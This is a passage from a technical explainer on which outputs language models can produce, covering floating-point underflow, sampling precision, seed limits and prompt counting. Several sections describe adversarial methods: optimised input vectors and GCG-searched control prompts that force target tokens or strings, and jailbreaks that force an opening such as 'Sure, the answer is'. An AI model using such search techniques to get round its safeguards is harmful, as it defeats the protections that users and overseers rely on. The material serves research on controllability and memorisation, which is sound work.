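Theorem B.3 shows that the surjectivity result does not extend to generation, but it does not rule out any particular two-token text. The vectors within distance C of b₁ may include some for which each token in question ranks first. A real language model also feeds back the input vector of the token it has chosen, not b₁ itself.

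Experiments that feed real tokens back to the model show that free input vectors can still control long outputs. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised a single input vector for each text without changing the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, or 792 for random words. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens, and they supplied the correct preceding text at each step, so a mistake could not affect later predictions.

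Meyer and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which the model had to generate the whole text greedily without an error. They also derived a limit. Suppose that each entry of an input vector lies between −r and r, and that the computer cannot distinguish values closer together than ε. Then m vectors with d entries each allow at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different inputs. Each input has one greedy output, so this also limits the number of outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n texts of n tokens, which exceeds the limit once n is large enough. Beyond that length, the largest possible share of texts that any input can produce falls by a factor of V with every extra token.

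In tests on Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost in proportion to the number of input vectors, as the formula predicts. In seven models, the simplest form of the bound allowed texts 8 to 20 times longer per vector than the experiments achieved.

### Finding an input that exists

Brouwer's theorem shows that a suitable input vector exists but gives no method for finding it. Gradient descent found one for all 45 GPT-2 texts, but Jiang and Haghtalab describe it as a heuristic that can fail, and say that finding an input may be intractable in the worst case. They do not regard this difficulty as a safety guarantee, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful outputs, and people regularly find jailbreaks.

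To search for an input that produces y, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the attacker must also already know y. An attacker can therefore use this search to make a model repeat a dangerous recipe they already have, which gains them nothing, but not to obtain a new one. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk more serious in robotics, where an attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit something and lack only an input that makes the drone follow it.

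Many jailbreaks target only the start of an answer. The attacker searches for a prompt that makes the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", and the model then continues with details the attacker did not know. Surjectivity concerns only whether an input can force the opening phrase. Whether useful instructions follow depends on what the model has learned and how likely it is to continue after such an opening. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of an output an attacker must specify before a search can find an input that produces the rest.

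## Small probabilities that round to exactly zero

The proof that a softmax never outputs zero assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they round every result to a value they can store. A small enough positive result rounds to zero, which is called underflow. A token can therefore have a probability of exactly zero even if the decoding rule excludes no tokens.

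### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a significand multiplied by a power of two. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2². The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the significand bits determine how closely spaced the numbers are. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two 16-bit formats. Float16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 significand bits, and the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.001. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 significand bits. It covers about the same range as the 32-bit format float32, but its next number after 1 is about 1.008.

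The significand is normally at least 1. Once the exponent reaches its minimum, most formats let the significand drop below 1 to represent even smaller numbers, called subnormal numbers, with less precision. These can slow a calculation down, so some systems replace them with zero, which is called flush-to-zero.

### The logit gap that produces a zero

Software rarely calculates the softmax directly from the logits, because even e^89 is too large for float32. It first finds the largest logit, m, and subtracts it from every logit:

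P(v) = e^(z_v − m) / Σ_u e^(z_u − m)

Subtracting the largest logit from every logit doesn't change the softmax output in exact arithmetic. The largest exponential becomes e^0 = 1, so none can overflow. Whether a token's exponential underflows depends only on how far its logit is below the largest one.

*Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives the logarithm of the smallest positive number as −16.6 in float16 and −103 in float32. The exponential becomes zero about 0.7 nats (log 2) below these values, because a result larger than half the smallest positive number rounds up to that number.

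| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap beyond which the exponential is zero | The same gap with flush-to-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 6.0 × 10^(−8) | 17.3 nats | 9.7 nats |
| bfloat16 | 9.2 × 10^(−41) | 92.9 nats | 87.3 nats |
| float32 | 1.4 × 10^(−45) | 104.0 nats | 87.3 nats |
| float64 | 4.9 × 10^(−324) | 745.1 nats | 708.4 nats |

Intel's version of bfloat16 has no subnormal numbers, so its limit is 87.3 nats. Softmax also divides by a sum between 1 and the vocabulary size, which can lower these thresholds by up to 12.5 nats for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

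When a token's term underflows in the shifted formula, the token gets a probability of zero, so the computed distribution no longer has full support. Blanchard and colleagues call this underflow harmless because the lost term is negligible in a sum that is at least 1, and it does leave the other tokens' probabilities almost unchanged.

In the five-token example, E is 25 nats below A, and e^(−25) is about 1.4 × 10^(−11), some 4,000 times smaller than the smallest positive float16 number. Float16 therefore rounds it to zero, while the other three formats keep it. Temperature divides the gap, so it can change whether E rounds to zero. The table assumes that the hardware keeps subnormal numbers.

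| Temperature | Gap between A and E | float16 | bfloat16 | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 1 | 25 | zero | positive | positive | positive |
| 0.25 | 100 | zero | zero | positive | positive |
| 0.2 | 125 | zero | zero | zero | positive |
| 0.03 | 833 | zero | zero | zero | zero |

At very low temperatures, even likely tokens underflow. If the second most likely token is 1 nat below the most likely one, the gap at T = 0.009 is 111 nats, so in float32 only the top token has a nonzero probability and sampling becomes greedy decoding. When logits are capped at ±30, as in Gemma 2, no probability can underflow in float32 at temperature 1, because the gap is at most 60 nats and dividing by the softmax sum adds at most 12.5. At T = 0.5 the gap can reach 120 nats, which is enough to underflow.

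### Real software and real logits

Common inference programs use float32 for this step. vLLM's sampling code converts the logits to float32 before it applies temperature and truncation and randomly draws a token. OLMo-core, the library behind the OLMo models, also selects tokens in float32 by default.

A token that underflows in float32 has a probability below 1 in 10^45. Even if 256,000 tokens underflowed at the same step, their combined probability would be below 2 in 10^40, so no user would notice the loss. In float16, however, a token's exponential rounds to zero if it is below about 3 in 100 million, so 256,000 such tokens could together have had nearly 0.8% of the probability at one step.

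Measurements of real logits suggest that gaps large enough for float32 underflow are unusual at temperature 1. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, ran ten models with up to 3 billion parameters on text from ten books and sorted the logits at each position. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the logit of the token with rank r was close to

z_(r) = μ − α log r

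where μ depends on the context and α was typically 1.4 to 1.7. The 2,000th token is therefore about 11 to 13 nats below the first. Training creates most of this gap. In the Pythia models, α was about 0.2 before training, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.5 nats.

If the same line continued to the end of a 128,000-token vocabulary, the last token would be 16 to 20 nats below the first. The true gap is probably larger, because *Top-nσ* (2024) reports that most tokens' logits follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whose lower tail falls much faster than this line. If all 128,000 logits were Gaussian with the same slope over the top 2,000, the lowest would be roughly 38 to 46 nats below the highest. That is still well below float32's limit, although larger models or very confident predictions could have wider gaps. At T = 0.2, every token more than about 21 nats below the top one underflows,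 which would be around half the vocabulary under the Gaussian estimate.

### Zeros that appear only in the measurement

A program can also compute a probability of zero for a text that the model could easily produce. In the earlier example, greedy decoding always produces a 100-token text in which each token ranks first with a probability of 0.3. A program that multiplies these probabilities in float32 gets zero from the 87th token onwards. In float64, the same happens from the 619th token of a longer text with the same probabilities. This doesn't affect generation, because the decoding rule uses only the probabilities for the current step, not the product for the whole text.

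Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids this problem. The logarithm of 0.3 is −1.204, so the text has a log-probability of −120.4, which any of the four formats can store at its usual precision. Even the floor for a 1,000-token output from Gemma 2, about 10^(−31,466), has a logarithm of about −72,000, which float32 can store.

The program must also avoid calculating the softmax first and taking its logarithm afterwards, because the logarithm of an underflowed probability is minus infinity. *TwinTURBO* (2025) gives the standard rewriting, which calculates the log-probability directly from the logits:

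log P(v) = z_v − m − log Σ_u e^(z_u − m)

For E this is −20 − 5 − 0.354 = −25.354. Float16 can store that as about −25.36, but it rounds the corresponding probability to zero.

A deployed system may be unable to produce a token even if it reports a finite log-probability for it. By default, vLLM computes its returned log-probabilities from the original logits, before it applies temperature, penalties, bans on particular words or truncation. A tester can therefore see a log-probability of −5 for a token that top-p has removed. vLLM has a setting that returns the values after processing instead.

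Rounding near 1 can also hide unlikely tokens. Bfloat16 rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1, so all the other tokens appear to have a combined probability of zero. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would be infinite for such a rounded value, so *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses differences between log-probabilities, which stay finite.

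### Rounding near a truncation cutoff

Rounding matters more when it moves a token across a truncation cutoff, because that token can be fairly likely. vLLM samples in float32, but by default it calculates the logits in the model's own format, often bfloat16. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125. Converting a rounded logit to float32 does not recover the lost digits.

Suppose the top logit is 25 and the software applies min-p with a fraction of 0.01, which removes tokens more than 4.605 nats below the top one. A token with a logit of 20.42 is 4.58 nats below, so min-p should keep it. But bfloat16 rounds 20.42 to 20.375, which widens the gap to 4.625, so min-p removes the token and its probability drops from about 1% of the top token's to exactly zero. Rounding can also make min-p keep a token it should remove. If the logits are 25.05 and 20.44, the exact gap is 4.61,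 but bfloat16 rounds them to 25 and 20.5, which narrows the gap to 4.5.

vLLM's min-p code keeps a token if its probability is at least the threshold and otherwise sets its logit to minus infinity. A tiny rounding difference can therefore determine whether a token is available.

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), mixed precision sometimes caused its models to drop the most probable token from consideration. The models calculated next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to float32, so the operations gave different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic introduced a workaround in December 2024. Removing it in August 2025 exposed a different bug, in an approximate version of top-k that sometimes returned completely wrong results.

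Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and moved more operations to float32. It noted that the correction could slightly change results near the top-p threshold, which it typically sets to 0.99 or 0.999.

### The same weights, different probabilities

Two programs can calculate different logits from the same weights and text, partly because the order of additions matters in floating-point arithmetic. Just above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and different programs split these sums differently.

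Researchers have measured the effect in reinforcement learning, where an inference engine generates outputs and a training engine updates the weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on a mathematics problem, using the same bfloat16 weights of Qwen3-8B. Most tokens had nearly identical log-probabilities. After "The problem states", however, the inference engine chose "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by a line break. Greedy decoding would therefore produce different texts on the two engines.

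In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest differences were close to 1 nat. Small differences can add up over a long output. If 1,000 tokens each differed by 0.01 nats in the same direction, the text's probability would differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the differences were independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical factor would be only about 1.4.

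The mismatch can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A slight rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, which then affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues measured the difference between the two engines' log-odds for each sampled token. The differences clustered tightly around zero in an ordinary model, as expected from bfloat16 rounding, but a few were very large in a mixture-of-experts model. After reinforcement learning, the ratio of the training engine's odds to the inference engine's odds averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so the ratio must have been above 3,000 for at least one token, a log-odds difference of more than 8 nats.

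These log-odds differences were about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens, so they change the log-probabilities of rare tokens most, as in the bound from Li and colleagues. A downward shift of 2 nats in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.93, but makes a one-in-a-million token about seven times rarer. Estimates of rare outputs are therefore especially sensitive to the engine used. A finite shift still cannot turn a positive probability into zero unless the result underflows or crosses a truncation cutoff.

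Researchers disagree about how much a better number format helps. Qi and colleagues argue that bfloat16's coarse rounding is the root cause of the mismatch and that switching to float16 virtually eliminates it. Float16 underflows at much larger values than bfloat16, but it has eight times as many steps between consecutive powers of two. These properties matter at different points in the calculation, so a system can use float16 inside the network and float32 for the softmax. Yu and colleagues found little benefit from float16 in three mixture-of-experts models, where it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with training that did not correct for the mismatch. Finer rounding makes mismatches in expert selection less likely but doesn't rule them out.

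Developers can remove the mismatch entirely by making both engines perform the same operations in the same order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) did this for Qwen3-8B and got bit-identical probabilities, even though only the inference engine split the model across four processors. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* uses the same approach to test whether the mismatch damages training. With a standard inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model's reward on its training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas with matching probabilities it rose to 0.753. The fixed order of operations makes generation slower.

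Without such measures, truncation can also keep different tokens in the two engines. Li and colleagues apply min-p separately to each engine's probabilities, so the inference engine can sample a token that the training engine's cutoff excludes. Their method then gives the whole output zero weight in the update.

The same thing can happen within a single engine. Services process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A token near the cutoff can therefore be unavailable on one attempt and available on the next, even if the user sends the same prompt.

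## Outcomes the random number generator cannot select

A token can pass every truncation cutoff and have a correctly stored positive probability, yet never be selected. This can happen because a program picks a token by combining the stored probabilities with random numbers, which also have limited precision. Float32 can store token E's probability of 9.75 × 10^(−12), because underflow begins only around 10^(−45). But E's chance of selection can still be exactly zero with either of the two standard sampling methods.

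### Inverse-CDF sampling

Dividing a line segment among the tokens and picking a random point on it is called inverse-CDF sampling. The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, is here the running total of the tokens' probabilities. As *A practical guide to computer simulations* describes the method, the program picks the token whose probability takes this total past the random number, u.

Suppose u is always a multiple of 2^(−24), or about 6 × 10^(−8). This is a natural step size for float32, which can store every such multiple between 0 and 1. Then u has about 16.8 million possible values, from 0 to 1 − 2^(−24), and we can assume they are equally likely.

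E comes last, so its piece of the segment begins at 1 − 9.75 × 10^(−12). Even the largest possible u is below that point, so the program never picks E. If E came first, its piece would run from 0 to 9.75 × 10^(−12), and u = 0 would select it. That happens once in 16.8 million draws, about 6,000 times as often as it should. If E came between A and B, the chance that any possible value of u fell inside its piece would be only about 1 in 6,000. And if the program also stored the running totals in float32, the piece would have no width, because adding E's probability to 0.702 gives 0.702 again after rounding.

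E's chance of selection is therefore either 0 or 2^(−24), depending on the order of the vocabulary, which is unrelated to what the model learned. Likely tokens are hardly affected. D's piece contains about 79,000 possible values of u, so its chance of selection differs from its probability by at most about 1 part in 79,000. Finer random numbers solve the problem for E. With a step of 2^(−53), which float64 allows, E's piece contains about 88,000 values.

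*Random Sampling* (Stark and Ottoboni, 2018) describes the same kind of error in statistical software. A common way to draw a whole number from 1 to m is to multiply a random fraction by m, round down and add 1. If the fraction has 32 bits and m is larger than 2^32, some numbers can never come up. For smaller m, some numbers may come up more often than others. When m was about 1.7 billion, R version 3.5.1 produced about 40% even numbers and 60% odd ones.

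### The Gumbel-max trick and the exponential race

The other method needs no running total, but it uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. For each token v, the program draws u_v between 0 and 1 and calculates

g_v = −log(−log u_v)

The sampler adds random noise g_v, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each token's logit z_v and picks the token with the highest sum. This method is called the Gumbel-max trick. Half of all draws lie between about −0.33 and 1.25, and only about 1 in 22,000 exceeds 10, so a token whose logit is far below the highest needs an exceptionally large draw to be picked.

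To see why this gives the right probabilities, let x_v = −log u_v. This is an exponential random variable: the chance that it exceeds any positive number s is e^(−s). We can also replace each logit with log P(v), which shifts all the sums by the same amount and doesn't change which is highest. The sum is then

log P(v) + g_v = log P(v) − log x_v = log(P(v)/x_v)

so the token with the highest sum is also the one with the smallest x_v/P(v). We can think of x_v/P(v) as the time at which token v finishes a race. The chance that v is still running at time t is e^(−P(v)t). The probability density for v finishing at time t while all the others are still running is

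P(v) × e^(−P(v)t) × Π_{u≠v} e^(−P(u)t) = P(v) × e^(−t)

because the probabilities add up to one. Integrating over all times from zero to infinity gives P(v), which is the probability that v should have. Some programs run this exponential race directly, without calculating the Gumbel noise.

### The limits of float32 noise

In exact arithmetic the noise has no upper limit, so any token can win. But Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, point out that it has a ceiling on a computer. The largest float32 number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24), so g_v cannot exceed

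−log(−log(1 − 2^(−24))) ≈ 16.64

In float64 the ceiling is 36.74. If u_v is a multiple of 2^(−24) and the program excludes exact zeros, the noise also has a floor. The smallest possible u_v is then 2^(−24), which gives

−log(−log 2^(−24)) = −log 16.64 ≈ −2.81

The noise can therefore make up a gap of at most 16.64 + 2.81, or about 19.4 nats, which happens when a token gets the highest possible draw and the highest-scoring token gets the lowest. E is 25 nats below A. E's highest possible sum is −20 + 16.64 = −3.36, while A's lowest is 5 − 2.81 = 2.19, so the sampler never selects E, however many times the user tries.

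Allowing exact zeros barely changes E's chance of being selected. If u_v is 0, the noise is minus infinity and token v loses to any token with finite noise. E's best sum is also below D's worst finite sum, −2.81, so E could win only if A, B, C and D all drew zero at the same step. The probability of that is 2^(−96), or about 1 in 10^29.

Less extreme tokens can still win, but too rarely. On this grid, the smallest values of x_v are very close to 1, 2, 3 and so on times 2^(−24), each with a probability of 2^(−24). A token with a small probability p therefore finishes the race at time a, 2a, 3a and so on, where a = 2^(−24)/p. The chance that all the others are still running at time ka is about e^(−ka), so

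P(selected) ≈ 2^(−24) × (e^(−a) + e^(−2a) + e^(−3a) + …) = 2^(−24) / (e^a − 1)

The table gives the results when the top token has a probability of 0.7.

| Correct probability | Probability of selection | Share of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−5) | 9.97 × 10^(−6) | 99.7% |
| 10^(−6) | 9.7 × 10^(−7) | 97% |
| 10^(−7) | 7.3 × 10^(−8) | 73% |
| 10^(−8) | 1.5 × 10^(−10) | 1.5% |
| 10^(−9) | 0 | 0% |

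The documentation for JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, describes a similar limit. JAX's sampling function uses the Gumbel-max trick, and by default its float32 results are biased for events with a probability below about 10^(−7). A more precise mode lowers this limit to about 10^(−14), which would be enough for E, but roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

Temperature changes the gaps before the program adds the noise. At T = 2, E is 12.5 nats below A and appears about 98.5% as often as its softmax probability implies.

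The 19.4-nat limit is far stricter than the float32 underflow limit of about 104 nats. If the earlier Gaussian estimate for a 128,000-token vocabulary is right, between about half and three-quarters of the tokens are too far below the most likely token to be selected at temperature 1. Each has a probability below 3.6 × 10^(−9), so together they hold less than 0.05%. Top-p with p = 0.999 or lower would remove them all anyway, because the tokens ranked above them already total more than 99.9%. The noise limit does matter to someone who has turned truncation off to see the whole distribution.

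### When the error changed the generated text

Zheng and colleagues found the ceiling while studying masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, the sampler either leaves each blank empty or fills it with a token.

Using many steps makes the probability of each outcome at a given step very small. With 2,048 steps and the usual schedule, each blank has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being filled at the first step. If a word should fill a blank 1 time in 10,000, its probability at that step is about 5 × 10^(−8). By the formula above, sampling with float32 noise would select it about half as often as it should.

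One experiment tested whether the ceiling caused repetitive text by generating eight samples with each of three versions of the sampler. The third version used 64-bit numbers but scaled them to impose the 32-bit ceiling.

| Sampler | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit ceiling | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Generative perplexity measures how hard it is for another model, here GPT-2 Large, to predict the generated text. Researchers usually treat a low value as a sign of quality, but repetitive text also scores low. Entropy here measures the variety of tokens within a text. Imposing the ceiling on the 64-bit sampler almost reproduced the 32-bit results. Even with only eight samples per version, this is good evidence that the ceiling caused the difference.

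The error made masked diffusion models look better than they were. In earlier comparisons, they seemed to overtake ordinary language models at around 2,000 steps. After Zheng and colleagues corrected the sampling, the masked diffusion models had a perplexity of about 100, compared with less than 40 for an ordinary model of the same design. In an extreme case, a model that used 50,000 steps with the faulty sampler wrote a passage that was mostly the word "lane".

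Zheng and colleagues prove that the ceiling increases the ratio between the probabilities of likely and unlikely tokens, much as a lower temperature does. In a diffusion model, it also makes the sampler fill some blanks sooner than others, which they consider the main cause of the repetition. A model that writes one token at a time always fills the next position. They found no notable problem with 32-bit sampling in such a model, or in a diffusion model restricted to filling one blank at a time.

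This matters for chatbots because many of them run on models that write one token at a time. According to Zheng and colleagues, models such as Llama and Mistral use a sampling function from the machine-learning library PyTorch. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, tested that function, which they describe as an exponential race in float32. They drew 400,000 times from an artificial distribution whose top token had a probability of 0.38. The combined frequency of the tail tokens was 0.993 ± 0.011 times the correct value, so they saw no sign of the ceiling. They also tested a hand-written Gumbel sampler, which gave 0.969 ± 0.048, but with only 20,000 draws that result is too imprecise to show a bias.

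These tests show that float32 sampling reproduces the bulk of the distribution well when a model writes one token at a time. They could not have detected a missing token as rare as E, because perplexity and entropy are averages over whole texts, and a token with a probability of 10^(−8) is expected to appear only 0.004 times in 400,000 draws. Whether a particular program can produce such a token depends on how it turns random bits into noise.

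### Counting seeds

Even a sampler with unlimited precision may be unable to produce some long texts. Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. Stark and Ottoboni describe it as having an internal state, a function that turns the state into an output, and a function that updates the state. A starting value, called the seed, sets the initial state, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.

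If the prompt, model, settings and arithmetic are fixed, the seed determines the whole text. If each request uses a 64-bit seed, the model can then produce at most 2^64 texts, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A text that involves 1,000 choices between two tokens has 2^1000 possible versions, or about 10^301. The seeds can produce at most 1 in 10^281 of them, even if the softmax gives every version the same positive probability.

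Stark and Ottoboni use this argument, the pigeonhole principle, to show that common generators have too few states for some statistical work. A generator with a 32-bit state has about 4.3 billion states, but 13 items can be arranged in 6.2 billion ways, so some arrangements can never occur. With a 64-bit state, a program can draw at most 7.5% of the possible samples of 10 items from 500. The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python and R, has a state of 19,937 bits, but it can produce fewer than 1% of the arrangements of 2,084 items.

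A small seed limits how many sequences a random number generator can produce, even if the generator has a large state. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) warns that modern generators have far more possible starting states than there are whole-number seeds, and that machine-learning software often oversimplifies seeding. A Mersenne Twister started from a 32-bit seed can begin in at most 4.3 billion of its states. The same limit applies to a generator that combines the seed with a counter that can grow forever, because each seed still gives only one sequence.

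A service could also keep one generator running across many users' requests. The text would then depend on the generator's state when the request arrived, so the number of possible texts would be limited by the number of states rather than the number of seeds. Or the service could keep adding random bits from a physical source, such as electrical noise. *Space-Entropy Lower Bounds for Random Sampling* (2026) notes that a sampler must change its state or take in a fresh random bit to produce any outcome with a probability below 1. Without fresh bits, a sampler with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state. A steady supply of fresh bits removes any fixed limit on the number of texts it can produce.

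For a single prompt, any text that a user had a realistic chance of seeing probably comes from at least one seed. If the 2^64 seeds behave like independent draws, a text with probability q comes from 2^64 × q of them on average, and the chance that none produces it is about e^(−2^64 × q).

| Probability of the text | Expected number of seeds that produce it | Chance that no seed produces it |
|---|---|---|
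| 10^(−15) | 18,000 | practically 0 |
| 10^(−19) | 1.8 | 16% |
| 10^(−20) | 0.18 | 83% |
| 10^(−25) | 0.0000018 | 99.9998% |

Even with perfect random numbers, a text with a probability of 10^(−20) would take 10^20 attempts on average, which is more than the number of seeds. A small change to the prompt may make the text reachable, because the same seeds produce different texts when the logits change. If a prompt raises the text's probability to 1%, about one seed in a hundred produces it.

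Missing texts are also hard to notice. Stark and Ottoboni prove that a generator with too few states must give biased results for some statistic. But when they looked for such bias in the Mersenne Twister, they found none that was consistent and large enough to detect in about 100,000 repetitions.

Short seeds can make a token unreachable even when the sampler is perfectly precise. With 64-bit seeds, about 180 million seeds would make E the first token. With 32-bit seeds, the expected number is 0.04, so there is about a 96% chance that no seed does. A tester who uses a fixed list of seeds, such as 1 to 100, to make results repeatable can reach even fewer outputs. Apart from rounding differences, running the same prompt again with those seeds gives the same 100 texts, so the extra runs are not new attempts to find a rare output.

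## Finite context windows and the number of possible prompts

For a fixed prompt, the number of seeds limits how many texts a model can produce. A user can also change the prompt, but the context window limits the prompt's length, so the number of possible prompts is finite too. Greedy decoding gives each prompt exactly one output, so it cannot produce more distinct outputs than there are prompts.

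With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of prompts of at most N tokens is

V + V² + … + V^N ≈ V^N

because the last term is far larger than all the others combined. There are V^n possible outputs of n tokens, so these prompts can reach a share of at most about V^(N−n) of them. If V is 100,000 and N is 10, there are about 10^50 prompts and 10^55 outputs of 11 tokens. At most about 1 in 100,000 of those outputs is reachable. For outputs of 20 tokens, the share is at most 1 in 10^50.

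Sampling can produce many outputs from one prompt, but their probabilities add up to at most one. Suppose we give each n-token output y the prompt s that makes it most likely. Then

Σ_y max_s P(y | s) ≤ Σ_s Σ_y P(y | s) ≤ number of prompts ≈ V^N

Dividing by V^n shows that the average output has a probability of at most about V^(N−n), even with the prompt that makes it most likely. With ten-token prompts, this limit is 1 in 100,000 for 11-token outputs and 1 in 10^50 for 20-token outputs. So although sampling can technically reach every output, most 20-token outputs would never appear in practice.

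### Exact strings and kinds of behaviour

Nearly all the strings in this count are gibberish that nobody wants, and a user who wants a phishing email doesn't need one exact wording.

Suppose we sort all possible outputs into kinds, such as polite refusals and working phishing emails. A counting argument proves that some kind is unreachable only if there are more kinds than prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token prompts and 10^50 ten-token prompts, and each prompt could in principle reach a different kind. The argument also never shows that a particular output is unreachable. A short request to list the numbers from 1 to 1,000 elicits thousands of tokens, because the model can work out the text from the request.

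An arbitrary string has no such shortcut, because the prompt has to supply whatever information about the string the model's weights do not. For a random string, that is nearly all of it. If the user puts the string in the prompt and asks for a copy, and the model copies perfectly, the prompt only has to be a few tokens longer than the output, which is close to the minimum length that a counting argument allows.

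### Steering a single token

Counting gives an upper limit on what prompts can elicit. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested what prompts do elicit by searching for short control prompts that, placed before a fixed piece of text, control a model's next token. The reachable set for that text contains every output that some control prompt elicits. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and targets if control prompts of at most k tokens miss no more than a share ε of the targets. For example, if k = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of ten tokens or fewer elicit at least 97% of the targets.

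The fixed texts in the main test were 8 to 32 tokens long and came from Wikipedia. For control prompts of up to three tokens, the researchers tried every token in the vocabulary directly before the text, kept the one that made the target most likely, and then did the same for the position before it. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with random tokens and uses gradients to find promising replacements. The table gives the results for Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, under greedy decoding.

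| Target token | Text–target pairs | Reached with at most 10 control tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| A token drawn uniformly by rank | 616 | 46.43% |

The search reached 98.64% of the true next tokens on Llama-7b and 97.00% on the larger Falcon-40b, and about 85% to 86% of the 75 most likely tokens on both. The third test, in which most targets started out very unlikely, covered only Falcon-7b. Four or fewer control tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets that the search reached, a token's original rank had almost no relation to the prompt length it needed. A low probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that no other prompt can make the token likely.

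The search failed on 330 of the 616 tokens drawn by rank. A shortage of prompts cannot explain these failures, because Falcon-7b has 65,536 tokens and therefore as many one-token prompts as possible targets. The failures also don't prove that the tokens are unreachable. For ten-token prompts, GCG tested 768 candidates in each of 34 rounds, or about 26,000 of roughly 10^48 possible prompts. The search was exhaustive only for one-token prompts, so the 46.43% of tokens it reached is a lower limit on the share that can be reached with ten tokens.

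In the test with true next tokens, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially with prompt length. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this trend continues beyond ten tokens.

### A limit for one attention head

The same paper proves that a short control prompt cannot always overcome the fixed text, at least within a single attention head. At each position, the head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called value vectors, that it computes from the tokens. If g is the total weight of the fixed tokens before normalisation and D is that of the control tokens, the output is

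(g × x + D × u) / (g + D)

Here x is what the head would output without a control prompt, and u is the weighted average of the control tokens' value vectors. The weight of one control token is at most e^α, which depends on the head's weight matrices and the lengths of the input vectors. So D is at most k × e^α for k control tokens. The length of u is at most L.

To produce a target vector exactly, the control tokens must cancel the part of x that is perpendicular to the target. If that part has length x_⊥, the control tokens have to contribute g × x_⊥ in the opposite direction, and they can contribute at most k × e^α × L. The target is therefore unreachable if

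x_⊥ > k × e^α × L / g

Suppose g is 1,000, e^α is 20, L is 1 and x_⊥ is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.02k, so no control prompt of fewer than 25 tokens can produce the target.

The limit weakens in proportion to the length of the control prompt. It also concerns an exact output vector, and a token can rank first without the model producing that exact vector. Real models have many heads and layers, with other operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues describe extending the theorem to that case as an open problem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any of the 330 missed tokens is unreachable.

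### Longer targets

Bhargava and colleagues tested only single tokens. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a whole string under greedy decoding. They wanted to measure memorisation, because if a short prompt elicits a longer string exactly, the rest of the information must come from the model's weights. Their search starts with five random tokens and improves them with GCG. It then tries again with one token fewer if it found a working prompt, or five more if it didn't.

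Researchers searched for prompts that would make Pythia models output each of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and never found a prompt shorter than its target. This result is expected for any model, because there are far fewer short prompts than longer strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, at most about 1 in V strings of a given length can have a shorter prompt. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the expected number of such strings among 100 random ones is at most about 0.002.

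The researchers also found no shorter prompts for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. The counting argument does not imply this result, because news sentences are a tiny fraction of all strings and a model could in principle have short prompts for all of them. But Pythia-1.4B had a shorter prompt for almost half of the famous quotations. Some Wikipedia sentences also had one, mainly those that occur many times on the internet.

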